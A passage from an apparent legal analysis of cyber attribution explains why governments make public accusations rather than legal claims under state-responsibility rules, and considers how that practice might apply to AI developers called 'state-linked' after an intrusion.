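A public accusation is also easier to make than a legal claim. According to Chen and colleagues, no government that has published its views on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind an accusation. The Chinese members of the group add that a false accusation may not be a wrongful act if no countermeasures or acts of self-defence follow. A legal claim might force a government to reveal how it spies on the other state's networks. The government would also have to name the rule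 that the other state broke, and its own intelligence services may want to keep doing the same thing. Officials can avoid these problems by calling a group "state-sponsored" or "linked to" an intelligence service. These phrases leave open whether anyone gave the instructions that Article 8 requires.

This habit could be risky with AI developers, because commentators already describe some of them as extensions of their governments. A minister who calls a developer "state-linked" after an intrusion has not alleged anything that would justify suspending a treaty. Before suspending one, the minister's government would need to know what the other state's officials had asked the developer to do, and the logs and contracts that could show this would probably be in that state.
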